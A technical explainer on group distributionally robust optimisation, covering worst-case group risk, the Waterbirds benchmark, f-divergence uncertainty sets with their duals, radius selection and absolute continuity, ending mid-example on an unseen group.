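# Group distributionally robust optimisation: worst-case risk, divergence constraints and absolute continuity

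## What problem does group distributionally robust optimisation address?

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model to perform well on each of several known groups of data, not just on the data as a whole. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training examples, whereas group DRO minimises the highest of the groups' average losses. It is part of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on probabilities that the decision-maker does not fully know.

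### Risk and the training average

Take a classifier, a model that assigns a label y to an input x, such as the label "waterbird" to a photograph. The letter θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how bad the model's output is on one example: close to zero for a confident correct label, larger for a wrong one. If examples come from a probability distribution P, the model's risk under P is its expected loss,

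R_P(θ) = E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

The risk under P can't be computed exactly because P is unknown. We only have n training examples drawn from P, and the empirical distribution P̂ₙ puts weight 1/n on each. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the θ that minimises the risk under P̂ₙ, which is the average loss over the examples, (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The case for ERM assumes that the model will later meet examples from the same distribution P. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) name two common ways this assumption can fail: the sample may have been biased, or the world may have changed since it was collected. Performance can suffer badly even when the training data include plenty of relevant examples. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) tested two language models on Yelp reviews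 of restaurants and businesses, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). A model trained on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32, while one trained on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% newswire reached 43. Newswire made up most of the second model's average training loss, so training favoured newswire at the expense of reviews.

### A good average over a failing group

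The standard demonstration in image recognition is a dataset called Waterbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset, which supplies a pixel-level outline of each bird, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, puffins and mallards) count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

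In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background is a spurious attribute because it predicts the label for most training images but has no bearing on what kind of bird the picture shows. Label and background divide the 4,795 training images into four groups. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) gives the number of images in each group.

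| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, on these images. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two labels.

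The average barely reflects this. A group in which the model gets 40% of images wrong lowers the average by 40% of that group's share of the images. For either of the two large groups, that would be at least 8.8 percentage points, but the average is only 2.7 points below 100%, so the failing group must be one of the two small ones. If it is waterbirds on land, its errors lower the average by about half a point. Even mislabelling every waterbird on land would lower it by only 1.2 points.

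The 97.3% is an average of the accuracies on each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the training set. It is the accuracy to expect on new photographs that arrive in the same proportions as the training photographs. Sagawa and colleagues needed the weights because in their test set, unlike the training set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A test set with the training proportions would hold too few images of the small groups to measure accuracy on them. They also balanced the validation set, the held-out data for choosing training settings, and they warn that practitioners will rarely have this advantage.

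The size of the gap varies from one training run to another. Chakraborty and colleagues list an ERM-trained ResNet50 with 98.1% accuracy on average and 76.8% on the worst group, which is well above 60.0% but still leaves a gap of more than 20 points. Sagawa and colleagues, in the same paper, also found large gaps on two datasets whose correlations nobody had planted, unlike Waterbirds, whose makers chose the 95% themselves. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, hair colour is the label and gender the spurious attribute, and blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so the smallest group consists of implied sentences that contain a negation, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples. Despite being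 artificial, Waterbirds has remained a common test case. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reuses its original splits, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses the same 4,795 images as its training data.

### Group shift

A group, in this literature, is a part of the data that someone has marked out in advance. Write P_g for the distribution of examples inside group g and p_g for the group's share of the training distribution. With m groups,

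P = p₁P₁ + p₂P₂ + … + p_mP_m.

A group shift changes each group's share of the data but leaves the distribution P_g within each group unchanged. The new distribution is Q = q₁P₁ + … + q_mP_m, where the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to one. If R_g(θ) is the model's risk within group g, then its risk under Q is q₁R₁(θ) + … + q_mR_m(θ). The group risks stay the same, and only their weights change. For example, if a quarter of all photographs came from the worst group of the ResNet50 with 60.0% worst-group accuracy, errors in that group alone would take ten percentage points off average accuracy.

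Hu and colleagues describe the same assumption as a two-step process in which a category is drawn first, then an example from within it. Only the first step differs between training and test. The categories might be the class labels themselves, or finer types within a class, such as influenza A, B and C under the label "flu". They might also be the times and places of data collection, since examples from one setting will probably become more or less common together. The user has to define the groups using knowledge of what is likely to change. Group DRO needs each example's group during training, but the model does not receive it at test time.

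The definition of group shift does not cover the arrival of a new group. If photographs of waterbirds on city rooftops began to appear, no choice of weights on the four existing groups would produce them. The definition also excludes changes within a group, such as a move from daytime to night-time pictures of the sea. Whether a change counts as a group shift can therefore depend on how the groups are defined. An increase in waterbirds on land relative to waterbirds on water is a group shift with the four Waterbirds groups. If the only groups are waterbirds and landbirds, the same change occurs within the waterbird group, so the definition does not cover it.

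### The worst-case objective

If one knew the future shares, the remedy would be simple: weight the training examples to match them and minimise the weighted average. DRO is for the case where one does not know them but can say which distributions are possible. Let 𝒬 be that collection, the uncertainty set (much of the literature calls it the ambiguity set). The objective is

min_θ sup_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

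The supremum, "sup", is the largest value that the risk reaches or approaches as Q ranges over 𝒬. ERM is the special case in which 𝒬 contains only the distribution P̂ₙ.

The formula is usually read as a game between a learner, who chooses θ, and an adversary, who chooses Q. The minimum is outside the supremum, so the learner chooses first and the adversary then picks the worst distribution for that model. The adversary is only a name for the inner maximisation. It need not represent a real attacker, and the worst distribution may never occur.

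The two objectives can favour different models. Suppose group A makes up 95% of the training data and group B the other 5%. One model errs on 2% of A and 40% of B, while a second errs on 6% of A and 10% of B. ERM selects the first because its average error is lower, at 3.9% against 6.2%. If an adversary can choose any mixture of the two groups, it puts all the weight on B for either model, so group DRO compares 40% with 10% and selects the second. The second model's average error is 2.3 points higher if the training proportions persist, but if the two groups become equally common, it errs on 8% of cases and the first on 21%.

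In this example the adversary needed only one group. The same holds whenever it may choose any mixture, because a weighted average of group risks cannot exceed the largest one. Group DRO therefore amounts to minimising the largest group risk.

The objective is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. As Oren and colleagues point out, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the test risk for every test distribution in 𝒬, and one can write the objective down without knowing which of them will occur. The bound does not apply to test distributions outside 𝒬, and it is of little use when it is high. One could make 𝒬 large enough to be sure it contains the future test distribution, but the worst case might then be so bad that no model has a low risk under it.

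### From a newsvendor to neural networks

The idea is much older than its use in machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of the newsvendor problem. A seller must order s units of stock before learning the demand D, and loses money on unsold units as well as on missed sales. Scarf supposed that the seller knows only the mean μ and the variance σ² of demand, and looked for the order with the best worst case over all distributions that have that mean and variance. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) restates his central step: the expected unmet demand is at most

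½ (√(σ² + (μ − s)²) + μ − s).

If the seller orders the mean demand, the bound on the average shortfall is σ/2. In one of Scarf's own cases, demand has a mean of 50 and a variance of 50. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so a seller who orders 50 units will fall short by at most about 3.5 on average. The shortfall reaches this bound if demand is equally likely to be roughly 43 or 57.

*On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) states that Scarf's worst case always has this form, with demand taking just two values. The worst case may change with the order quantity, as one would expect if the adversary moves second. The same paper notes that critics have sometimes found the model too conservative. Their criticism is understandable, since few sellers face demand that is always either 43 or 57 newspapers.

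Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set that fixes only those two numbers will include some that the seller's sales records would rule out. In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (published in *Management Science* in 2013), Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011) instead estimated the probability of each outcome from past data and included only the distributions close to that estimate. They defined "close" using an f-divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The radius of the resulting ball can come from a statistical confidence level, say 95%, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

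In 2018, Hu and colleagues argued that in classification a divergence ball gives the adversary too much freedom by letting it reweight every example separately. They introduced groups by requiring all examples in a category to share one weight. Oren and colleagues applied a similar restriction to language models in 2019. They sorted sentences into topics automatically and let the adversary change the mix of topics, but capped how far any topic could rise above its training share. Later that year, Sagawa and colleagues removed the cap, allowing every mixture of groups, and applied the method to neural networks large enough to fit all their training data.

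Since Scarf, the objective has kept the same form, a minimum over decisions of a supremum over distributions. Formulations differ in the set of distributions the adversary may choose from. Everything else depends on that set, including what the guarantee covers and how much average performance is given up for it.

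## How does a divergence ball define the worst case?

A divergence ball is the uncertainty set that contains every distribution Q within a distance ρ of the training distribution P. The user chooses the radius ρ and how to measure the distance from P to Q. The worst case for a given model can then be calculated, and it has a simple form for the common distances.

### Measuring distance with an f-divergence

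The calculation starts from the density ratio r = dQ/dP. If a kind of example has probability 0.1 under P and 0.4 under Q, its ratio is 4, meaning that it is four times as common under Q. The ratio exists only if Q gives no probability to events that have none under P (in symbols, Q ≪ P). An f-divergence is the average, under P, of a function of this ratio:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r)],

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. When Q equals P, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. For any other Q, r is above 1 in some places and below 1 in others, but its average under P is still 1, because the probabilities under Q must sum to one. For a convex function, the average of f(r) is at least f of the average of r (Jensen's inequality), so the divergence can't fall below f(1) = 0.

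*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the functions for three common divergences. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalise large weights.

| Divergence | f(t) | Effect on f of doubling a large t |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | t log t | Slightly more than doubles |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | Roughly quadruples |
| Total variation | \|t − 1\|/2 | Roughly doubles |

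Papers use different conventions, and only some of the differences matter. Kuhn and colleagues write the KL function as t log t − t + 1, which leaves the divergence unchanged because r − 1 averages zero. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) puts a factor of one half in front of the chi-squared function, so a radius of 0.5 there is equivalent to a radius of 1 without the factor. KL and chi-squared are also not symmetric, so swapping P and Q produces a different ball.

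### A two-group example

Suppose group A makes up 90% of the training distribution and group B makes up the other 10%. The model has a loss of 0.1 on every example in A and 0.9 on every example in B. The mean loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The variance is 0.9 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.72² = 0.0576, so the standard deviation is 0.24.

An adversary who wants to raise the risk will move probability from A to B. There is no point in treating examples within a group differently, since they all have the same loss and uneven weights would only use up divergence. Let b be the share of B under Q. The risk is then 0.1 + 0.8b, and the weights are r = (1 − b)/0.9 on A and r = b/0.1 on B. Putting these into the chi-squared divergence gives

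D(Q‖P) = 0.9((1 − b)/0.9 − 1)² + 0.1(b/0.1 − 1)² = ((b − 0.1)/0.3)².

At radius 1 the adversary can therefore raise b from 0.1 to 0.4, and the worst-case risk is 0.42. Examples in B count four times as much as before and those in A two-thirds as much.

### From distributions to weights

Most problems have many different loss values, so there is no single share b to solve for. The general method is to replace the unknown distribution Q by the weights r. Hold the parameters θ fixed and write ℓ for the loss. Since E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[rℓ], the worst-case risk over the ball is

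sup { E_P[rℓ] : r ≥ 0, E_P[r] = 1, E_P[f(r)] ≤ ρ }.

The first two conditions make Q a probability distribution, because probabilities can't be negative and must sum to one. The last condition keeps Q inside the ball. When the empirical distribution P̂ₙ replaces P, the weights are n numbers r₁, …, rₙ, one for each training example, and the adversary maximises the reweighted training loss (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢℓᵢ. Hu and colleagues write the objective in this form.

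### The dual

A dataset with a million examples has a million weights. A standard device from convex optimisation, the dual problem, reduces the search to two numbers. Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the divergence constraint and a multiplier η to the requirement that the weights average 1. This gives the Lagrangian

L(r, λ, η) = E_P[rℓ] + λ(ρ − E_P[f(r)]) + η(1 − E_P[r]).

For weights that meet the constraints, the λ term is non-negative and the η term is zero, so L is at least the reweighted risk. Maximising L over all non-negative weights, including those that break the constraints, therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk for every λ ≥ 0 and every η.

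Collecting the terms that contain r gives

L = λρ + η + E_P[r(ℓ − η) − λf(r)].

Nothing in this expression connects the weight of one example to the weight of another, so we can maximise over each weight separately. For λ > 0 and a single example with loss ℓ, the maximum is

sup_{t ≥ 0} {t(ℓ − η) − λf(t)} = λ f*((ℓ − η)/λ), where f*(s) = sup_{t ≥ 0} {st − f(t)}.

The function f* is the convex conjugate of f, and for the usual divergences it has an explicit formula. The last step is to choose the λ and η that make the upper bound as small as possible:

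sup_{Q: D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ} E_Q[ℓ] = inf_{λ ≥ 0, η} { λρ + η + E_P[λ f*((ℓ − η)/λ)] },

with the value at λ = 0 taken as a limit. The two sides are equal, so the bound is exact. The reason is that the original problem has a linear objective and convex constraints, and for ρ > 0 the constant weights r = 1 satisfy the divergence constraint with room to spare. Duchi and Namkoong take the general result from the optimisation theorist Alexander Shapiro. Ben-Tal and colleagues had worked out the case of finitely many outcomes.

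The right-hand side is an average under P alone, and it has two unknown scalars, λ and η, however large the dataset is. If the loss is convex in θ, the expression is jointly convex in θ, λ and η, so one minimisation can replace the game between learner and adversary. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the worst-case risk rises as the radius grows.

In practice, the dual can be hard to optimise for large models. Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, call stochastic gradient methods on it "notoriously unstable", because f* can behave badly even for standard divergences. With KL, for instance, f* is an exponential, so a few high-loss examples can dominate a training step. Duchi and Namkoong avoid this problem on moderately sized datasets by using a fast bisection search to compute the exact worst-case weights at each step, then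 following the gradient of the reweighted loss.

### KL gives exponential weights

For f(t) = t log t, the maximum of st − f(t) is at t = e^{s−1}, and the conjugate is f*(s) = e^{s−1}. Minimising the dual over η forces the weights to average 1. What remains is

inf_{λ > 0} { λρ + λ log E_P[e^{ℓ/λ}] },

and the worst-case weights are

r = e^{ℓ/λ} / E_P[e^{ℓ/λ}].

Each example's weight grows exponentially with its loss. The multiplier λ works like a temperature. When λ is large, the weights are almost equal, and as it falls, they concentrate on the examples with the highest losses.

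In the two-group example, the adversary reaches b = 0.4 at a KL radius of 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.311, and the corresponding λ is about 0.446. The two groups' losses differ by 0.8, so an example in B gets e^{0.8/0.446} ≈ 6 times the weight of an example in A, which matches the ratio of the earlier weights, 4 and two-thirds.

Exponential weights can cause problems when losses are unbounded. As Duchi and Namkoong note, the worst case over a KL ball is finite only if E_P[e^{ℓ/λ}] is finite for some λ. For chi-squared, a finite variance of the loss is enough. A rare example with an enormous loss therefore has more influence under KL, which is dangerous if the loss is that large only because somebody mislabelled the example.

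### Chi-squared gives a variance penalty

For f(t) = (t − 1)², the unconstrained maximiser of st − f(t) is t = 1 + s/2. If s ≥ −2, this value is non-negative and f*(s) = s + s²/4. For smaller s, the constraint t ≥ 0 puts the maximum at t = 0, so f*(s) = −1.

Suppose first that no weight hits zero. With μ for the mean loss under P and σ for its standard deviation, the dual becomes

μ + λρ + E_P[(ℓ − η)²]/(4λ).

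The best η is the mean μ, which turns the last term into σ²/(4λ). The best λ is then σ/(2√ρ), and the worst-case risk is

μ + √ρ σ,

with weights r = 1 + √ρ(ℓ − μ)/σ. The weights rise in a straight line with the loss, where for KL they rise exponentially. In the example at radius 1, the formula gives 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, as before. Here λ is 0.12, so a small increase in the radius adds to the worst-case risk at a rate of 0.12 per unit.

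The formula is exact only when all the weights are non-negative. For problems with finitely many outcomes, Shida and Ito (2025) give a condition in *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* that is equivalent to the smallest loss exceeding μ − σ/√ρ and the largest exceeding μ + √ρσ. In the two-group example, both requirements fail at ρ = 9, where B has all the weight and the worst-case risk is 0.9. Increasing the radius further doesn't change the weights or the risk, although μ + √ρσ keeps growing. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the formula remains an upper bound in every case.

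Duchi and Namkoong derive another version that is exact at every radius. Without their factor of one half, it reads

inf_τ { τ + √(1 + ρ) · √(E_P[(ℓ − τ)₊²]) },

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Only losses above the threshold τ contribute. At radius 1 in the example τ is −0.06, below both losses, so both groups count. At radius 9 it reaches 0.1, the loss of group A, which then drops out. Minimising the worst case over a chi-squared ball therefore means minimising a measure of the upper tail of the losses, and a larger radius restricts attention to a smaller part of the tail.

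### A cap on the weights gives CVaR

Another option is to leave the adversary free to use any weight up to a limit 1/α, and forbid anything larger. This corresponds to an f that is zero for t between 0 and 1/α and infinite beyond. Its conjugate is (s)₊/α, and the dual reduces to

CVaR_α = inf_η { η + (1/α) E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] }.

This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst fraction α of the distribution. The adversary does best by giving the highest losses the maximum weight 1/α until the total probability reaches one, and giving everything else zero weight.

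With α = 0.1 in the example, the cap is 10, the worst tenth of the distribution is exactly group B, and CVaR is 0.9. With α = 0.25, the worst quarter contains all of B and some of A, and its average loss is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1)/0.25 = 0.42. A chi-squared ball of radius 1 gives the same value, because both it and a cap of 4 on the weights let B rise to 40%.

CVaR is the risk on the worst hidden subpopulation of size α or more, whoever its members are, because a distribution Q satisfies the cap exactly when P is a mixture that contains Q with a share of at least α. Duchi and Namkoong show that other f-divergence balls also correspond to worst-case mixtures of CVaRs at different levels, but they find it hard to say precisely which subpopulation sizes a given ρ protects.

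With total variation, the worst-case risk combines CVaR with the maximum loss. The adversary moves a mass ρ from the lowest losses to the highest. In the example, a radius of 0.3 lets it move 30% of the mass from A to B, and the risk is again 0.42. The settings below all give the same two outcomes.

| Ball | 40% of the mass on B, worst-case risk 0.42 | All the mass on B, worst-case risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
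| Chi-squared | ρ = 1 | ρ = 9 |
| KL | ρ ≈ 0.311 | ρ ≈ 2.303 |
| Total variation | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
| CVaR | α = 0.25 | α = 0.1 |

The match is this neat only because the example has two loss values, so each ball just limits the share of B. With many different losses, the worst-case distributions would have different shapes, and no conversion between radii would hold for every model.

Divergence balls are also used beyond image classification. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) builds them around human preference data, so that a language model tuned on one population's preferences might still suit another's. The KL version trains with importance weights, and the chi-squared version solves a one-dimensional dual problem.

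### A radius for sampling error

The same formulas serve two different purposes, depending on what happens to ρ as the amount of data grows.

In the first, the future distribution is assumed to be P itself, and the worry is that P̂ₙ differs from P by chance. More data make the difference smaller, so the radius should shrink too, in proportion to 1/n. Setting ρ = c/n in a chi-squared ball around P̂ₙ gives a worst-case risk of

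μ̂ + √(c/n) σ̂,

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the training losses. This has the same form as the upper end of a textbook confidence interval for a mean. For a one-sided 95% interval, the multiplier √c is about 1.645, and c is about 2.7. If a sample of 100 had the same proportions as the two-group example, the worst-case risk would be 0.219. With 10,000 examples it would be 0.184, close to the average of 0.18.

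Used this way, DRO penalises variance. If two models have the same average training loss, it selects the one whose losses vary less, and whose true average is therefore known more precisely. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) shows that a chi-squared ball and an explicit variance penalty are exactly equivalent when the sample variance is high enough for all the weights to stay non-negative. A smaller radius makes this condition easier to satisfy.

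The choice of divergence matters little when the radius is small, as it is for small sampling errors, but a good deal when the ball must cover large shifts. Kuhn and colleagues prove that for a bounded loss and a smooth f, scaled so that its second derivative at 1 is 2, the worst-case risk is μ + σ√ρ plus an error that vanishes faster than √ρ. The KL function has a second derivative of 1, so √(2ρ) replaces √ρ. At a KL radius of 0.01, the approximation gives 0.214 for the two-group example, and the exact value is 0.216. At a radius of 0.311, it gives 0.369, well short of the exact 0.42.

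### A radius for a real shift

In the second use, the test distribution differs from P. More training data will not reduce that difference, so the radius has to stay fixed as n grows. Hu and colleagues note in a footnote that earlier researchers who let the radius decay were protecting the ordinary risk against the effects of a finite sample, whereas a constant radius guards against an actual change between training and test. In the two-group example, a chi-squared radius of 1 gives a worst case of 0.42 with either 100 examples or a million.

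Choosing ρ from a 95% confidence level gives a confidence statement about P, but hardly any protection if group B becomes four times as common. With 10,000 examples, the ball in the calculation above lets the share of B rise only from 10% to about 10.5%.

A fixed radius can also make learning slower. Duchi and Namkoong study how quickly the worst-case risk of the trained model approaches the best achievable one. If f grows like t² or faster, the gap shrinks at the rate 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as much data. If f grows like t^1.5, the divergence penalises large weights less and the rate falls to n^(−1/3), so halving the gap takes about eight times as much data. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. This is because the examples the adversary weights heavily are rare, so a sample contains few of them.

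One of their simulations shows the benefit of the slower learning. They trained linear classifiers on 100 points whose labels depended on a direction in five-dimensional space, with a tenth of the labels flipped, and then rotated the direction in the test data. ERM had the lowest average loss with no rotation, but the order reversed as the rotation grew, and the most robust version, with f growing like t^1.5, did best. Their radius was 0.5, or 1 in the chi-squared convention without the factor of one half. A short calculation shows that the test distribution leaves the chi-squared ball once the rotation exceeds about 25 degrees. The guarantee therefore does not explain the gains at larger angles, which are an empirical finding.

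### Choosing the radius

For sampling error, a confidence level gives a principled way to choose the radius, but the result may be larger than necessary. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that radii from concentration inequalities, which bound the chance of an unrepresentative sample, can be conservative, and that bootstrap and validation methods adapt better to the data. (Wasserstein balls measure distance by how far probability mass has to move.) These methods don't help with a real shift, because a sample from P can't show how future data will differ from P.

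The usual substitute is to choose the radius by validation. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a coverage rule in a problem much like the newsvendor's, where each unit of shortfall costs 20 times as much as a unit of stock. For each candidate radius, the procedure finds the best decision and its worst-case cost. It then counts the validation batches whose average cost is no higher than that worst-case cost, and picks a radius that covers at least 90% of the batches. This tests the upper bound directly, but the radius will cover future batches only if they resemble the validation data.

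Duchi and Namkoong try to build some distribution shift into the validation data. They sort the training examples by label value, split them into five equal groups, and hold out a fifth of each group. They then train with different settings of f and ρ and score each model by its loss on the worst of the five held-out sets. If a small dataset from a worse-than-average subpopulation is available, they tune on that instead. In their simulations, both methods did well on hidden subpopulations, with a moderate loss in average performance. The approach assumes that variation within the data is a fair proxy for future shift, but nothing in the theory supports this. They describe the right choice of f and ρ as an important open question.

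A designer can also choose the radius by preference, without estimating the shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists this as an alternative to confidence levels and validation, with the radius controlling a trade-off between robustness and conservativeness. For chi-squared balls, √ρ is the weight on the standard deviation in the variance formula. Shida and Ito varied the radius when designing a patrol route to reduce the time taken to reach a location. Across the range of solutions, the mean time changed by up to 3% and its standard deviation by up to 14%. A designer can use these figures to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile, but a radius chosen this way gives no reason to believe that the future distribution lies inside the ball.

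The radius may be hard to interpret even for someone who knows which shift to expect, because its effect depends on the size of the group. Under chi-squared, raising a group's share from p to b takes a radius of (b − p)²/(p(1 − p)). A radius of 1 lets a group with a 10% share grow to 40%, but a group with a 1% share can reach only about 11%. To put all the mass on a group, the adversary needs a radius of (1 − p)/p, which is 9 for group B but about 85 for the 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 Waterbirds images. A ball of that size also lets the adversary put all the mass on any other 56 training images, including the hardest to classify or mislabelled ones.

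## Why must the worst-case distribution be absolutely continuous with respect to the training data?

A larger radius lets the adversary use more extreme weights, but a weight only changes how much an existing case counts. If a kind of case has probability zero in training, no weight can bring it into the average. Any worst-case distribution Q obtained by reweighting the training distribution P is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that Q puts no probability where P has none. For KL and chi-squared balls, this condition follows from the divergence. For total variation and some other divergences, it is an extra restriction, and the worst-case risk can be much higher without it.

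### Events with probability zero

Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P (Q ≪ P) if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Suppose a wildlife camera took 60% of its training photographs by day, 40% at dusk and none at night. Its later photographs might follow any of these three distributions.

| Distribution | Day | Dusk | Night | Absolutely continuous with respect to P? |
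|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (training) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Q₁ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Q₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Q₃ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |

Weighting each dusk photograph by 2.25 and each daytime photograph by one sixth turns P into Q₁. Q₂ has no dusk photographs, so their weight is zero. Absolute continuity allows training cases to be missing at test but doesn't allow new ones to appear, so Q₂ ≪ P is true and P ≪ Q₂ is false. Likewise, in a group shift, a training group may be missing at test.

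Absolute continuity is exactly what the density ratio needs in order to exist. This is the Radon-Nikodym theorem, which Johann Radon proved for Euclidean space in 1913 and Otto Nikodym proved in general in 1930. For probability distributions, it states that if Q ≪ P, there is a function r ≥ 0 such that

Q(A) = E_P[r · 1_A] for every event A,

where 1_A equals 1 when A occurs and 0 otherwise. Any two functions with this property agree except on an event of probability zero under P. The identity extends from events to losses, which gives the reweighting formula E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[rℓ]. The converse is easy to check. If P(A) = 0, then r · 1_A is zero with probability one under P, so its average is zero and Q(A) must be zero too.

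The formula fails for Q₃. If the model's loss is 0.2 by day, 0.5 at dusk and 3 at night, the risk under Q₃ is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.85. Night photographs have probability zero under P, so they contribute 0 × r × 3 = 0 to an average under P for any finite weight r. The correct weights for day and dusk, 0.83 and 0.75, give only 0.25. These weights average 0.8 under P because they leave out the fifth of Q₃ that consists of night photographs. Scaling them up to average 1 gives 0.31, the risk under Q₃ for photographs not taken at night. No other non-negative weights that average 1 could give 0.85, because the highest loss on the training data is 0.5.

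With continuous data, absolute continuity requires more than staying within the range of the data. If P is uniform between 0 and 1, a distribution that always produces exactly 0.3 is not absolutely continuous with respect to P, because P assigns probability zero to any single value.

### When the divergence enforces the condition

Whether a divergence ball can contain something like Q₃ depends on how fast f grows. Suppose Q gives mass u to a case whose training probability is a tiny number ε. The weight on that case is t = u/ε, and its contribution to the divergence is ε f(u/ε) = u · f(t)/t. As ε shrinks to zero, t goes to infinity and the contribution approaches u · f_∞, where

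f_∞ = lim_{t→∞} f(t)/t.

The definition of an f-divergence therefore extends to any Q. If u is the total mass that Q puts where P has none, and r is the density ratio for the rest of Q, then

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r)] + u · f_∞.

When f grows faster than linearly, f_∞ is infinite. Any mass that Q places outside the support of P then makes the divergence infinite, so no ball of finite radius around P contains Q. When f grows linearly, f_∞ is finite, and such mass adds only a finite amount to the divergence. The table gives the growth rates and the divergence that results from moving 5% of the mass to an unseen case while shrinking everything else in proportion. Kuhn and colleagues also list most of these growth rates.

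| Divergence | f(t) | f_∞ | Divergence with 5% on an unseen case | Can a training case vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL of Q from P | t log t | ∞ | ∞ | Yes |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | ∞ | ∞ | Yes |
| Total variation | \|t − 1\|/2 | 1/2 | 0.050 | Yes |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 0.051 | Yes |
| KL of P from Q | −log t + t − 1 | 1 | 0.051 | No |
| Chi-squared of P from Q | (t − 1)²/t | 1 | 0.053 | No |

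The last column depends on the value of f at t = 0. Reversing the arguments of KL or chi-squared makes f(0) infinite, so every training case must keep some probability, but unseen cases become possible. Kuhn and colleagues explain that when the possible outcomes are discrete and P̂ₙ is the centre, the reversed KL ball contains the distributions under which the observed data have at least a chosen likelihood. Giving zero probability to an observed outcome makes that likelihood zero, while moving a little probability to unobserved outcomes lowers it only slightly.

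The order of the arguments in the divergence can make a large difference. *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* (2019) gives 1 − 1/(1 + ρ) as the most mass that a distribution in a chi-squared ball of radius ρ can put on a point outside the sample. This holds when P̂ₙ is the first argument, and at radius 1 it allows half of the mass to go to an unobserved point. When Q is the first argument, as in the other DRO formulas here, no mass can go to such a point.

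Absolute continuity is necessary for a finite KL or chi-squared divergence, but not always sufficient. Kuhn and colleagues describe the two conditions as equivalent, which is true for these divergences when there are finitely many outcomes but can fail when there are infinitely many. For example, let P give outcome k = 1, 2, 3, … the probability 2⁻ᵏ, and let Q give it a probability proportional to 1/k². Both give every outcome a positive probability, so Q ≪ P. But Q's tail is so much heavier that its KL and chi-squared divergences from P are both infinite, so no KL or chi-squared ball of finite radius around P contains Q.

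Increasing the radius does not remove this restriction. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) points out that a sufficiently large f-divergence ball contains every distribution that is absolutely continuous with respect to its centre. The threshold is f(0) + f_∞, which is 1 for total variation and infinite for KL and chi-squared. If the centre is a sample of n distinct points, however, a radius of n − 1 is enough for chi-squared and log n is enough for KL. With the 4,795 Waterbirds images, a KL ball of radius 8.5 already contains every possible reweighting of the training set, so increasing the radius further adds no distributions.

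### An unseen group

Adding a third group to the two-group example shows how much the restriction matters. Group A has 90% of the training mass and a loss of 0.1, and group B has 10% and a loss of 0.9. Group C never occurs in training, and the model has a loss of 5 on it. Adding C leaves the ordinary risk at 0.18.

An unrestricted total-variation ball of radius 0.05 lets the adversary move 5% of the mass anywhere. It takes the mass from A, where the loss is lowest, and puts it on C:

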